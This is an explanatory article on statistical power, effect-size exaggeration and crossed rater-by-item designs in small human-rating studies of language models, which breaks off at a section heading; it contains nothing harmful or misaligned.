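# Statistical power and inference in small human-rater studies of AI model behaviour

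## How a human rating study works and how its conclusions can fail

A human rating study measures how a language model behaves by having people judge its outputs. Researchers use human raters when no program can settle the question, for instance whether a reply flatters the user or whether a refusal made sense. The raters score a sample of outputs, and the researchers average the scores and draw a conclusion about the model. That conclusion nearly always extends beyond the sample. If three people compare models A and B on a hundred prompts, the researchers usually want to know whether B would do better than A on similar prompts, as judged by similar people.

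Small studies run into problems when researchers generalise from the sample. They often miss real differences and tend to overstate the ones they find. This problem is old, but it seems to get less attention than it once did. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) sorted 257 papers on how to evaluate language software by the concerns they raise. None of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 fell into the category covering significance thresholds and small samples. The author checklists for ACL and NeurIPS, two of the main publication venues, have no questions about these issues either.

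### An invented study, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether the new version of its assistant, model B, gives more candid feedback than the old version, model A. The researchers choose 100 prompts in which a user asks for an opinion on a piece of work, and each model answers each prompt once. Three raters then each score all 200 outputs for candour from 1 to 5, giving 600 ratings. The researchers subtract one from each rating and divide by four, so that ratings run from 0 to 1 and one step on the original scale equals 0.25. In the usual notation, N = 100 items (an item is a prompt with its two outputs), K = 3 ratings per output and R = 3 raters in total.

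For each prompt, the researchers average the three ratings of B's output, do the same for A's, and subtract A's average from B's. This gives 100 differences. Suppose B averages 0.67 and A 0.62. The effect size is the gap of 0.05, a fifth of a step on the original scale. The individual differences vary widely around it because B does much better on some prompts and worse on others. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.25. The standard error is then 0.25/√100 = 0.025. It measures how far the average of such a sample typically falls from the average over all prompts of that kind.

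The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally candid on average over all such prompts. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Here the gap is two standard errors from zero and p is just under 0.05, the conventional cut-off, so the researchers may call the difference statistically significant.

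A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.001 to 0.099, and intervals built this way capture the true gap in 95% of repeated studies. It is also the set of true gaps that the data do not reject at the 5% level. So B might be better by about a tenth of the scale, or by almost nothing. This calculation takes the three raters as given, and allowing for the chance that three other people would have scored differently usually widens the interval.

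### Scores, choices and labels

Direct ratings like these are easy to average, but they depend on how each person uses the scale, and one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight people rated the relevance of image captions from 1 to 5. Their average ratings came within about half a point of the dataset's reference ratings, but the individual raters agreed with one another noticeably less well.

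The main alternative is the pairwise preference, in which the rater sees both outputs and picks the better one, so nobody has to decide what a score of 4 means. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesis systems for Indian languages, raters heard two anonymous samples in random order and chose model A, model B, "both good" or "both bad". The last two options fix a weakness of the method, since a preference alone doesn't show whether either output was good. With more than two systems, researchers often fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system or text a latent score and makes the probability that one beats another a logistic function of the difference between their scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which scores from pairwise choices were more reliable than experts' direct ratings, but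 also criticises studies of either method for often leaving out the other as a baseline.

For a single pair of systems, the natural effect size is the preference margin, which is the share of judgments that favour one system minus one half. If 56% of judgments favour B, the margin is 0.06. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties and treats the result as a best case, because a tie gives no information about which system raters prefer.

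The third common format is a yes/no label, such as whether an output contains flattery. These labels discard a good deal of information. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired labels, uses only the prompts on which the two models' labels differ, so the other prompts contribute nothing to the comparison. If the invented study had used one yes/no label per output, and the models had received the same label on 90 of the 100 prompts, ten prompts would remain. For an exact test at the 5% level to find a difference, at least nine of those ten would have to favour the same model.

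### How large a difference a design can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference, given a real difference of a stated size. A study's power is therefore always relative to a specific gap, such as 0.05 or 0.10.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how sample size affects power with an example of two dialogue systems. Suppose that 65% of all people prefer system B. If researchers ask 100 people, they have a better than 80% chance of a significant result. If they ask 25, the chance is about 30%. A short simulation gives these figures. It draws 25 or 100 votes from this population, tests whether the share preferring B differs from one half, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the result is significant.

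The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. At 80% power, if estimates follow a normal distribution, this is 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 to reach the significance threshold and 0.84 so that 80% of samples get past it. The invented study has a standard error of 0.025, so its minimum detectable effect is 0.07. If the scatter stays the same, halving that figure takes four times as many prompts. Sampling more responses per prompt can also lower it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) retells an example by Miller (2024) in which doing so reduced the minimum detectable effect of an AI evaluation from 13.2% to 7.5%.

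Lee approximates the number of pairwise judgments a study needs for 90% power at the 5% significance level as 2.63 divided by the square of the preference margin. A margin of 0.15, meaning a 65% preference rate, requires about 117 judgments, and a margin of 0.06 requires about 731. These counts assume independent judgments, but a hundred judgments from the same rater are not all independent.

Studies with yes/no outcomes can require just as much data. Card and colleagues give an example in which two classifiers have the same outcome on 90% of test items and the new one is truly better by two percentage points. Power is about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000.

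Calculating power before a study requires an estimate of how much the data will vary, and an estimate from a small pilot can easily be too low. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an automated evaluation without human raters, projected its minimum detectable effects from five items. With twelve items, the actual minimum detectable effects were larger than projected because the added items varied more than the first five.

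### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

In the earlier example with 25 voters, 17 votes for B are not enough for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level (p is about 0.11), but 18 are (p is about 0.04). Eighteen votes is 72%, while B's true share is 65%, so every significant result in B's favour overstates B's lead, however carefully the study is run. With 100 voters the threshold is 61 votes, which is below the true share, so a significant result can be about right or even too low.

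| If 65% of people prefer B | 25 people asked | 100 people asked |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for B needed for significance | 18 (72%) | 61 (61%) |
| Power | about 31% | about 83% |
| Average share for B among significant results in its favour | about 76% | about 66.5% |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error, a significant result that exaggerates the true effect. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. If the effect is measured as the margin over one half, significant results exaggerate it by a factor of about 1.7 on average in the 25-person study and about 1.1 in the 100-person study. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin consider exaggeration a problem when power drops below 50%, and wrong signs a problem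 when it drops below 10%.

Suppose that B's true advantage in the invented rating study is 0.03. Power is then about 22%, and the significant estimates average 0.063, about twice the true value. The researchers who found 0.05 with p just under 0.05 could not tell from their own data that they were in this situation. The direction of their estimate is fairly reliable, though, because under the same assumption fewer than one significant result in 200 would favour A.

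A significant result is unlikely to have the wrong sign unless the true effect is very small relative to the noise. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 48% for all other parents. This difference of 8 percentage points was significant, but known influences on the sex ratio at birth mostly shift it by around one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the effect eightfold on average, because even 2,972 people are too few to estimate such a small difference reliably.

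Something similar happened in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, which kept adding items after its first results. One effect was +0.054 (p = 0.021) with 12 items and −0.005 (p = 0.65) with 25. The change shows that the first p-value was weak evidence of an effect, though the larger sample does not establish that the true effect is zero or negative.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* accepts these errors as teaching tools but argues that most studies have better options than reporting them, such as testing against the smallest effect that would matter instead of against zero. The objection has some force, because an exaggeration ratio depends on an assumed true effect, and a sceptic can always assume a tiny one. The ratio is also an average over hypothetical repetitions, so dividing a published estimate by it does not recover the true effect. Another proposed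 substitute is the critical effect size, which *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* defines as the smallest effect that can reach significance in a given design. It is 72% for the 25 voters and 0.049 for the invented rating study. Neither figure requires an assumption about the true effect, and a reader who sees the 72% can work out most of the problem unaided.

### What a non-significant result means

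When 65% of people prefer B, about seven in ten studies with 25 voters find no significant preference. Suppose that 16 of the 25 choose B, the closest possible result to 65%. The p-value is 0.23, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. It would be wrong to report that "users had no preference", because the study had too few voters to tell. Lee makes the same point about comparisons of language models, where an inconclusive human evaluation may only mean that the budget was too small.

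Showing that two systems are about equal requires a different test. The researchers first state how large a gap would be too small to matter. They may claim equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that distance of zero. This standard is hard to meet. In the invented study, the 90% interval extends 0.041 to either side of the estimate, so with a limit of 0.05 the observed gap would have to be smaller than 0.01.

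*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that "observed power", which is calculated after a study from the effect it observed, depends only on the p-value for a given test. In a simple test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to less. Researchers therefore cannot use high observed power to support the null hypothesis after a non-significant result, or low observed power to excuse that result.

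Worse, the usual interpretation of observed power reverses the strength of the evidence. Two studies with p-values of 0.06 and 0.60 have observed powers of about 47% and 8%. Under the usual interpretation, the first study better supports "no difference" because it had more power and still found no significant difference, yet its data are stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

Hoenig and Heisey extend the criticism to minimum detectable effects that researchers use after a study to interpret a null result. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student essays written with AI help, is a recent case. With about 20 essays per gender, the condition with a neutral model showed a non-significant difference of 0.22 standard deviations, against a minimum detectable effect of 0.875. The paper attributes the null result to insufficient power rather than an absence of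 bias. The data cannot support that conclusion, because the approximate 95% interval of −0.39 to 0.83 is compatible with substantial bias, no bias, or some bias in the opposite direction.

Gelman and Carlin argue that calculating power after the data are in can be legitimate, but only if the assumed effect comes from outside the study, for example from earlier literature. They do such a calculation for a survey of parents.

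### What the researchers still have to answer

The interval from 0.001 to 0.099 in the invented study depends on several assumptions that the calculation did not test. It assumes that three raters are enough to represent the people whose judgment matters, and that 100 prompts are enough to represent what users ask. It also assumes that the raters agreed about individual outputs, and that their averages do not mask a disagreement about what candour is. The raters must not have known or been able to guess which outputs came from the new model. Finally, candour must have been the only thing the researchers tested, rather than the one comparison out of a dozen that happened to have a p-value below 0.05.

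## What surveys of published papers find about study size, reporting and effect sizes

The invented study's three raters and hundred prompts are close to what researchers actually use. The largest recent count is in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* by Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026). They searched 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 for evaluations in which people judged long-form text, such as summaries, stories or dialogue. A keyword search and a majority vote among three language models left 1,891 papers. Five people then read a sample from 2024 and 2025 and confirmed that 284 fitted. For each of these, they answered 37 questions, including 20 about details that another team would need to reproduce the evaluation.

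Among the papers that state the number of raters, the median is three, and the spread implies that at least half of these studies had between two and four. The median number of rated examples is 170, with a range from 10 to 23,040. The number of raters is missing from 23% of the papers and the number of examples from 15%. Only 9% give a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human ratings. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to choose the sample size, so the true rate in this literature is very likely below about 1%.

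The median paper reports 7 of the 20 details, although Mei and colleagues expected most studies to need 15 or 16. Of the papers, 52% include the instructions to raters, 46% report how much the raters agreed, and 28% show the interface. The coding was lenient, since a paper got credit for any information on a point, however little.

A reader who saw only the two averages from the invented study could not work out its confidence interval, and so could not tell whether the difference was clear or might be close to zero. Readers of most of the 284 papers have the same problem unless the individual ratings have been released.

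### How reliable the coding is

Classifying papers is itself a rating task, and Mei and colleagues checked their coders on only five papers. Three of the coders and the two lead authors coded all five at the end of the training period. On yes/no questions, the three coders matched the lead authors' consensus 81% of the time on average, though another passage in Mei and colleagues' paper gives 73%.

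Either figure pools 23 questions, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. If 9% of papers give a standard error or something similar, a random set of five papers will include none that do about 60% of the time. Perfect agreement on that question might then show only that the coders can tell when the information is missing. One lead author later checked 105 papers that others had coded, which should have caught some mistakes.

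The coders were most likely to err by overlooking details, because a fifth of the papers describe their human evaluation only in an appendix. The shares of papers recorded as missing information may therefore be somewhat too high. The absence of power analyses is harder to explain by oversight, since the coders would have had to miss every one.

An appendix table in the paper also understates the standard errors, though this doesn't change any of the conclusions. The caption to the main chart gives the uncertainty of the reporting shares as 1 to 3 percentage points, which is about right for a sample of this size, but the table lists standard errors of about a tenth of a point. Those values equal the correct ones divided by the square root of 500, the number of times the researchers resampled their data. They measure the precision of the average over the resamples, which can be made as small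 as one likes by resampling more. The share of papers reporting a standard error or interval is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 13%.

### Comparison with papers from 2018 and 2019

Studies were about as small before the current generation of language models. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Card and colleagues (2020) surveyed the human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, another large conference in the field. They found 97 experiments in 86 papers and looked most closely at those with rating scales.

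| | Van der Lee and colleagues | Card and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the papers | 2018 | 2019 | 2024–2025 |
| Number of raters | median 4 | most often 3 | median 3 |
| Number of items | median 100 | 100 or fewer in 69% | median 170 examples |
| Number of raters not stated | 45% | 28% | 23% |
| Statistics for the human ratings | a statistical test in 33% | a significance test in 24% | a standard error, standard deviation or interval in 9% |

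Most rows of the table don't show a trend over time because the surveys counted different things. Mei and colleagues counted unique examples. If a study shows raters two systems' answers to 85 prompts, that could be 170 examples or 85 items, depending on the survey. The last row isn't evidence of a decline either, because a paper with a p-value and no measure of spread would count in the two older surveys but not in the newest one. The number of raters is the most comparable row, and it has hardly changed.

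In the older surveys, every rater saw every example in 83% of the 2018 papers that gave the relevant numbers. One unusually harsh or careless rater in such a study affects the whole comparison, and adding examples does not reduce that rater's influence. In the EMNLP papers, authors marked the best result in bold or with a star in 63% of experiments but ran a significance test in only 24%, so many readers saw a winner with no indication of whether chance could explain the result. Card and colleagues found only one power analysis, which gave too little detail for them to tell how it was done.

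### Fewer papers with human ratings, but more human ratings

The conference totals in Mei and colleagues add up as follows.

| Year | Papers on long-form text | Of these, with human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The share fell from 66% to 43% in 2025, yet the number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled in two years. These counts rest on the language models' votes, which were sometimes wrong. When people read 356 of the selected papers, they found that 72 did not belong. Of 50 long-form papers that the models had rejected, 3 did contain a human evaluation. Errors of this size could not explain the drop in share unless the error rates had changed a great deal between the two years. The number of long-form papers more than doubled in 2025, and part of the drop may have come from new papers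 on kinds of work that rarely involved human raters.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found a smaller decline over a longer period, with the share of text-generation papers that included human evaluation falling from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. They used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers and analysed 3,334 on text generation, including machine translation, which Mei and colleagues left out. The use of LLM judges, language models that rate outputs in place of people, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

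The data do not clearly show that LLM judges are replacing human raters. In a regression that also accounted for task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to include human evaluation, perhaps because authors who evaluate thoroughly use both. In the same regression, papers from 2025 were 0.86 times as likely as those from 2020 to have human raters (95% interval 0.74 to 1.00), so the evidence for a decline that the other factors don't explain is borderline.

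It is difficult to say whether reporting has improved since 2023. Mei and colleagues used a language model to answer their questions about all 1,891 papers, and they describe the results as similar from year to year. They checked the model against 125 hand-coded papers. It was right every time about power analysis, but none of those papers had one, so always answering "no" would have been equally accurate. For standard errors and intervals, the model was right 94% of the time, and always answering "no" would have been right about 90% of the time. With labels like these, a modest improvement in reporting could easily go unnoticed.

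### How large the reported differences are

Effect sizes are harder to survey than sample sizes, because someone has to extract the average ratings from each paper and put them on a common scale. Card and colleagues did this for 117 comparisons from 41 of the EMNLP papers, each between a new model and the best older system in the same experiment. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The differences in average rating had a standard deviation of 0.12, about half a step on a five-point scale.

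That figure overstates how much the true differences vary, because the variance of the observed differences is the variance of the true ones plus the variance from sampling error. If the typical standard error in these experiments was 0.05, the standard deviation of the true differences was about 0.11. If it was 0.10, the standard deviation was about 0.07. The papers mostly omit the information needed to decide between these.

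The comparisons also mix many kinds of quality. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 478 evaluations of single qualities, such as fluency or readability, from 165 papers. The papers did not define the quality in 58% of these evaluations and did not report the question raters were asked in 65%. They used 204 different names for what Howcroft and colleagues judged to be 71 distinct qualities, and the study's own coders often disagreed about which quality a name referred to. Two papers that each report an effect of 0.12 on "readability" may therefore have measured different things.

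The newer survey by Mei and colleagues does not update the figure of 0.12, because none of its 37 questions is about the size of the difference between systems. Anyone planning a study in 2026, for example of flattery, would have to rely on a pilot, on earlier studies of the same behaviour, or on the smallest difference worth finding.

### Publication bias and the shape of a funnel

Publication bias may also make reported effects too large, because results are more likely to be published if they are significant or favour the authors' own system. The absence of other results can sometimes be detected from the relationship between effect size and sample size in the published studies.

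Suppose that many teams repeat the invented study with different numbers of prompts. B's true advantage is 0.03 in every study, and the standard deviation between prompts is still 0.25. The table shows how the average published advantage depends on which studies are published.

| Number of prompts | All studies published | Only studies in which B scores higher | Only significant results in B's favour |
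|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| 400 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

If every study is published, estimates from small studies scatter widely and those from large studies cluster near 0.03, but the average is the same at every sample size. A plot of effect size against sample size then forms a symmetrical funnel. A study with 25 prompts needs a gap of about 0.10 to reach significance, so publishing only significant results removes the small studies with low or negative estimates. The funnel becomes lopsided, and the average effect is larger in small studies than in large ones. This is the exaggeration described in the previous section, across a whole literature. A simple numerical test for it is to check for a negative correlation between sample size and effect size.

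Card and colleagues ran this test on their comparisons, using the number of items as the sample size. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently, across all pairs of results, the one with more items has the larger effect. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no tendency either way. They found a tau of −0.07 (p = 0.32) and drew no strong conclusion from it.

They were right not to, because a tau of −0.07 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.21 to 0.07. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship and with a noticeable negative one. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 117 comparisons came from only 41 papers, and results from the same paper often share raters and outputs. Only 18% of the experiments had more than 200 items, so there were few large studies to show where the narrow end of the funnel lies. Card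 and colleagues also left out two large negative effects from experiments with 500 items. This was cautious, since including them would have made the correlation look stronger, but it shows how much a couple of results can affect the correlation.

The test might also miss real bias if the selection for publication is mild. Only 24% of experiments include a significance test, so significance is unlikely to be the main condition for publication. A more plausible condition is that the new model scores higher than the old one. In the table, this milder selection raises the average from 0.030 to 0.053 with 25 prompts and to 0.035 with 100. Those two averages differ by less than 0.02, while the results have a standard deviation of 0.12, so this kind of selection could be nearly universal and still leave no visible correlation.

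A clear negative correlation would not have proved bias either, because researchers who expect a large difference may reasonably collect fewer ratings. Some topics may also involve both expensive expert raters and large differences between systems, which would produce the same pattern even if no one withheld a result.

### When few raters and items may be enough

Survey counts alone do not show that a given study was inadequate. With 25 prompts and the scatter of the invented study, the standard error is 0.05. If B's true advantage were 0.20, the study would still have about a 98% chance of finding a significant difference, at least for the raters it used. Whether three raters and 100 items are too few depends on the size of the difference and how much raters and items vary. Simulations can quantify this, and a later section describes those by Card and colleagues.

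An omission from a paper also doesn't mean that the researchers skipped the step. A team may have trained its raters and hidden the names of the models, then cut the description to save space. Lack of space is a less convincing explanation for omitting a power analysis or the number of raters. A power analysis justifies the sample size, so a team that had done one would have had a good reason to mention it, and the count of zero in Mei and colleagues probably reflects actual practice. The number of raters takes three words to report, so leaving it out suggests that the researchers didn't consider it important.

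All of these surveys cover computational linguistics conferences, while much research on AI behaviour appears elsewhere. There is some overlap, since 26 of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues coded by hand dealt with safety topics such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), toxic language or made-up facts. Across the common topics, papers usually gave the number of raters and examples but seldom much else about the design. This is a weak reason to expect similar reporting habits in alignment research.

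### A form that includes a question about power

One proposed remedy is the standard questionnaire in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021). It records the details of a single human evaluation, covering the systems, the sample of outputs, the raters, the qualities they judged, and the ethical review. One question is "What is the statistical power of the sample size?", and the instructions cite Card and colleagues for how to calculate it.

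*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) splits this into three questions, on the method of the power analysis, the resulting power, and the location of the code. The instructions say that all experiments should include a power analysis, but researchers who did none may enter "N/A". A more serious weakness is that none of the questions covers the assumed difference between the systems. An entry of "80%" could therefore mean 80% power to detect a gap of 0.05 or only a gap of 0.30, and a reader would have to check the code to find out which. The form also treats power as a property of the sample of outputs, although the number of raters affects it too.

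*The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) reports that the form's main users were participants in an organised exercise to repeat published evaluations. Outside that exercise, people had completed it three times. Users found most of the form straightforward but time-consuming, and they had trouble with the power question, partly because power calculations were still unfamiliar in the field. Shimorina and Belz expect that researchers will tend to avoid the form unless a conference requires it, because completing it takes effort and mostly benefits later researchers.

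By 2025 the form had been used extensively, but mainly in the same series of exercises, where organisers and participants use it to describe original studies and their repetitions. By then it is too late to change the original study's sample size. Belz and Thomson would prefer researchers to complete the form before collecting data, as part of publicly registering the study's design. They also write that sharing the full details of human evaluations remains "practically unheard of".

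Only five of the 284 papers Mei and colleagues surveyed reported more than 13 of the 20 details they looked for. A paper with a completed datasheet would report most of those details almost automatically, so probably few of the papers came with one, though the survey did not record this directly.

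## Raters and items as two samples: the statistics of crossed designs

The confidence interval in the invented study, from 0.001 to 0.099, treats the three raters as fixed, but they are a sample too. If one of them is unusually fond of B's style, B gains a little on every prompt, and adding more prompts will not average that out.

Psychologists have worked on this problem for half a century, because their experiments sample both people and materials. Most of what they found applies directly to rating studies.

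### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to a mistake that was then routine in research on language. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain it with an experiment in which people decide whether strings of letters are English words. Suppose the researchers want to know whether people recognise verbs faster than nouns. The usual analysis took each person's average time for the verbs and for the nouns, and tested the difference across people. If the chosen verbs happened to be easy words, nearly everyone would be faster on them. The test would then find a difference between verbs and nouns in general, when the real difference was between the particular verbs and nouns chosen. Recruiting more people would make the wrong conclusion look more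 certain.

The researchers treated people as a random effect, a sample from a larger population to which the conclusion should extend. They treated the words as a fixed effect, as if no other words mattered. Clark argued that both were samples. In simulations by Barr and colleagues with 24 people and 12 words, a test that treated only the people as a sample gave a significant result 42% of the time when there was no true difference, instead of the nominal 5%. With 24 words, it did so 34% of the time. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases the error rate could be at least ten times the intended one.

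Language researchers responded by testing each effect twice, once across people and once across items, and accepting it if both tests were significant. This works better than either test alone, but each test still leaves out one source of variation. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, the double test had false-positive rates of 6% to 8%, which rose as people and items varied more in how strongly they showed the effect. Other fields took longer to respond. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) points out that studies of racial attitudes show participants photographs of particular people, yet analyses seldom account for the choice of photographs.

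Rating studies of language models tend to treat raters as fixed, because researchers average over the raters and test across the outputs. This is the reverse of the mistake psychologists make when they treat stimuli as fixed. Psychologists often have many participants and few stimuli, whereas an AI evaluation may have hundreds of outputs and three raters.

### The parts of a rating

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give a general treatment of such designs, building on their earlier work on power when an experiment samples both people and stimuli. The invented study has a crossed design, in which the same raters score both models' outputs for all the same prompts. Each rating is then a sum:

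rating = overall mean + system + item + rater + item×rater + system×item + system×rater + residual

An interaction term such as system×rater is the amount by which one rater's view of one system differs from what the rater's general harshness and the system's general quality would predict.

| Part of the rating | Example from the candour study | Effect on the gap between B and A |
|---|---|---|
| System | B is more candid in general | The quantity of interest |
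| Item | A terrible poem draws blunt replies from both models | Cancels |
| Rater | One rater gives low scores to everything | Cancels |
| Item×rater | One rater, a poet, is strict about all replies on poems | Cancels |
| System×item | B does unusually well on poems | Remains |
| System×rater | One rater likes B's style more than other people do | Remains |
| Residual | A rater misreads a single reply | Remains |

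Because every rater scores both models, the item, rater and item×rater terms are the same for both and cancel when the researchers subtract A's average from B's. This is a large benefit. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between raters made up 15% of the variance, differences between faces 26%, and raters' stable personal tastes for particular faces another 33%. If the same people had judged two edited versions of each face, all three sources of variance would have cancelled when the versions were compared. If different people had judged each version, the differences between raters would have remained.

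The remaining terms determine the uncertainty. Write v for the variance of a term, and assume that its values are independent and vary equally for the two systems. Averaging over N items divides the variance of the system×item term by N. Averaging over R raters divides the variance of the system×rater term by R. The residual differs for every single rating, so its variance is divided by N×R. The gap is a difference between two such averages, one for each system, which doubles everything:

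variance of the gap = 2 × [v(system×item)/N + v(system×rater)/R + v(residual)/(N×R)]

The standard error is the square root of this. The formula is equivalent to one in Judd and colleagues, but they and their online power calculator code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes their "slope" variances half as large as the interaction variances here.

If each model answers each prompt only once, the system×item term also includes chance variation in the quality of the model's answers to the same prompt. The residual includes any reaction specific to one rater and one model's answer to one prompt, because researchers cannot distinguish this from carelessness unless raters score the same output more than once.

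The system×rater variance is divided by the number of raters, R, but not by the number of items, N, so adding items lowers the standard error towards √(2v(system×rater)/R) but never below it. As Judd and colleagues describe, power therefore levels off below 100% if one of the two samples stays small. In their example, two conditions use different stimuli and have a true difference of half a standard deviation. With only eight stimuli in total, accounting for 30% of the variance, their formula implies that power never rises above about 20%, however many participants take part.

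### The invented study with both samples

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 for the system×item term, 0.05 for system×rater and 0.20 for the residual. The 100 differences between B and A, averaged over the three raters, would then have a standard deviation of about 0.27, which is reasonably close to the earlier figure of 0.25.

Even a system×rater standard deviation of 0.05, a fifth of a step on the five-point scale, can make raters disagree about which model is better. Each rater has one such deviation for A and another for B, so the gap between the models varies across raters with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If B's true advantage is 0.05, roughly a quarter of all possible raters would give A the higher average over a very long list of prompts.

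With three raters and 100 prompts, the formula gives 2 × [0.0225/100 + 0.0025/3 + 0.04/300] = 0.0024, so the standard error is 0.049. The system×rater term has by far the smallest standard deviation but contributes 70% of that variance, because its divisor is only three, the number of raters. The observed gap of 0.05 is about one standard error from zero, compared with two in the earlier calculation.

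The researchers must also estimate the variances, and an estimate of how much raters differ has only two degrees of freedom if it comes from three people. Judd and colleagues use Satterthwaite's standard approximation to combine the degrees of freedom of the different terms, which gives about three in total here. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 3.2 standard errors to either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. The table shows the effect on several designs, using the assumed variances. In a real study, the interval's width would also depend on how well the researchers happened to estimate those variances.

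| Raters | Prompts | Total ratings | Standard error | Approximate degrees of freedom | 95% interval: estimate plus or minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 0.049 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.042 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 100 | 800 | 0.044 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.032 | 26 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 30 | 600 | 0.048 | 30 | 0.10 |

For the original design, the interval around the observed gap of 0.05 runs from about −0.10 to 0.20. Using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error slightly but does not narrow the interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty then comes from having only three raters. Adding a fourth rater helps more than adding 900 prompts and requires far fewer extra ratings. With the original budget of 600 ratings, ten raters on 30 prompts would give about the same standard error as three raters on 100, but a much narrower interval.

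These results depend on the assumed variances. If the system×rater standard deviation were 0.01, the standard error with three raters and 100 prompts would be 0.028, and raters would hardly matter. But a study with three raters provides very little evidence about how large that standard deviation is.

### What happens if the analysis ignores the raters

The crudest analysis treats the 300 differences, one for each rater-prompt pair, as independent. Each has a variance of 0.13, so the calculated standard error is √(0.13/300), or about 0.021, but the true standard error is 0.049. If the two models are equally good, the researchers will find a significant difference about 40% of the time, rather than the 5% they expect.

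Averaging the three ratings for each prompt before testing, as the invented study did, only partly solves the problem. The calculated standard error is then about 0.027, and the false-positive rate is still about 28%. Adding prompts raises the false-positive rate, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the true one does not. With 1,000 prompts, treating the 3,000 differences as independent would produce a false positive about three times out of four.

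These rates apply when the researchers want to draw a conclusion about raters in general. If they only want to draw one about the same three people, the analysis of prompt averages is correct.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, obtained a similar figure from real ratings. They took 100 news articles, each with summaries by four systems and a reference summary, and divided the articles into 20 blocks of five. Three crowdworkers rated all the summaries in each block on a seven-point scale, and nobody worked on more than one block. The coherence study therefore had 60 raters and 1,500 ratings, and a separate study of repetitiveness had the same numbers.

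They fitted a mixed-effects model to each set of ratings. This is a regression that estimates the differences between systems together with random effects for raters and items. Their model let raters differ in harshness and in which systems they preferred, and let articles differ in their overall ratings and in which systems scored higher on them. They then set the average differences between systems to zero, generated artificial ratings from the model, and applied the tests that researchers commonly use, so any significant result was a false positive. Every simulated study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary, but the total number of raters varied from 3 to 300.

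With three raters who judged everything, the tests rejected the null hypothesis in about 40% of trials, both for coherence and for repetitiveness. With 60 raters, as in the actual study, the rate was still about three percentage points too high. It fell to 5% only when 300 raters each judged a single article and the analysis first averaged the ratings for each article.

The close match with the invented study is partly a coincidence, because its variances are made up. Still, Steen and Markert's simulations use rater variation estimated from 60 people, so a rate of around 40% is realistic for at least one common kind of task. Their raters were crowdworkers with brief instructions, who may differ more in their preferences than trained raters do. The inflation could be smaller with expert raters, but it would be zero only if they had identical preferences between the systems.

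Readers often cannot tell how serious the problem is in a published study. A paper that reports three ratings for each of 100 summaries might have used three raters or 300. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarisation systems from 2017 to 2019 and found a full description of who rated what for only 26. In almost all of those 26, a small number of people judged everything.

### Crossed, nested and batched assignment

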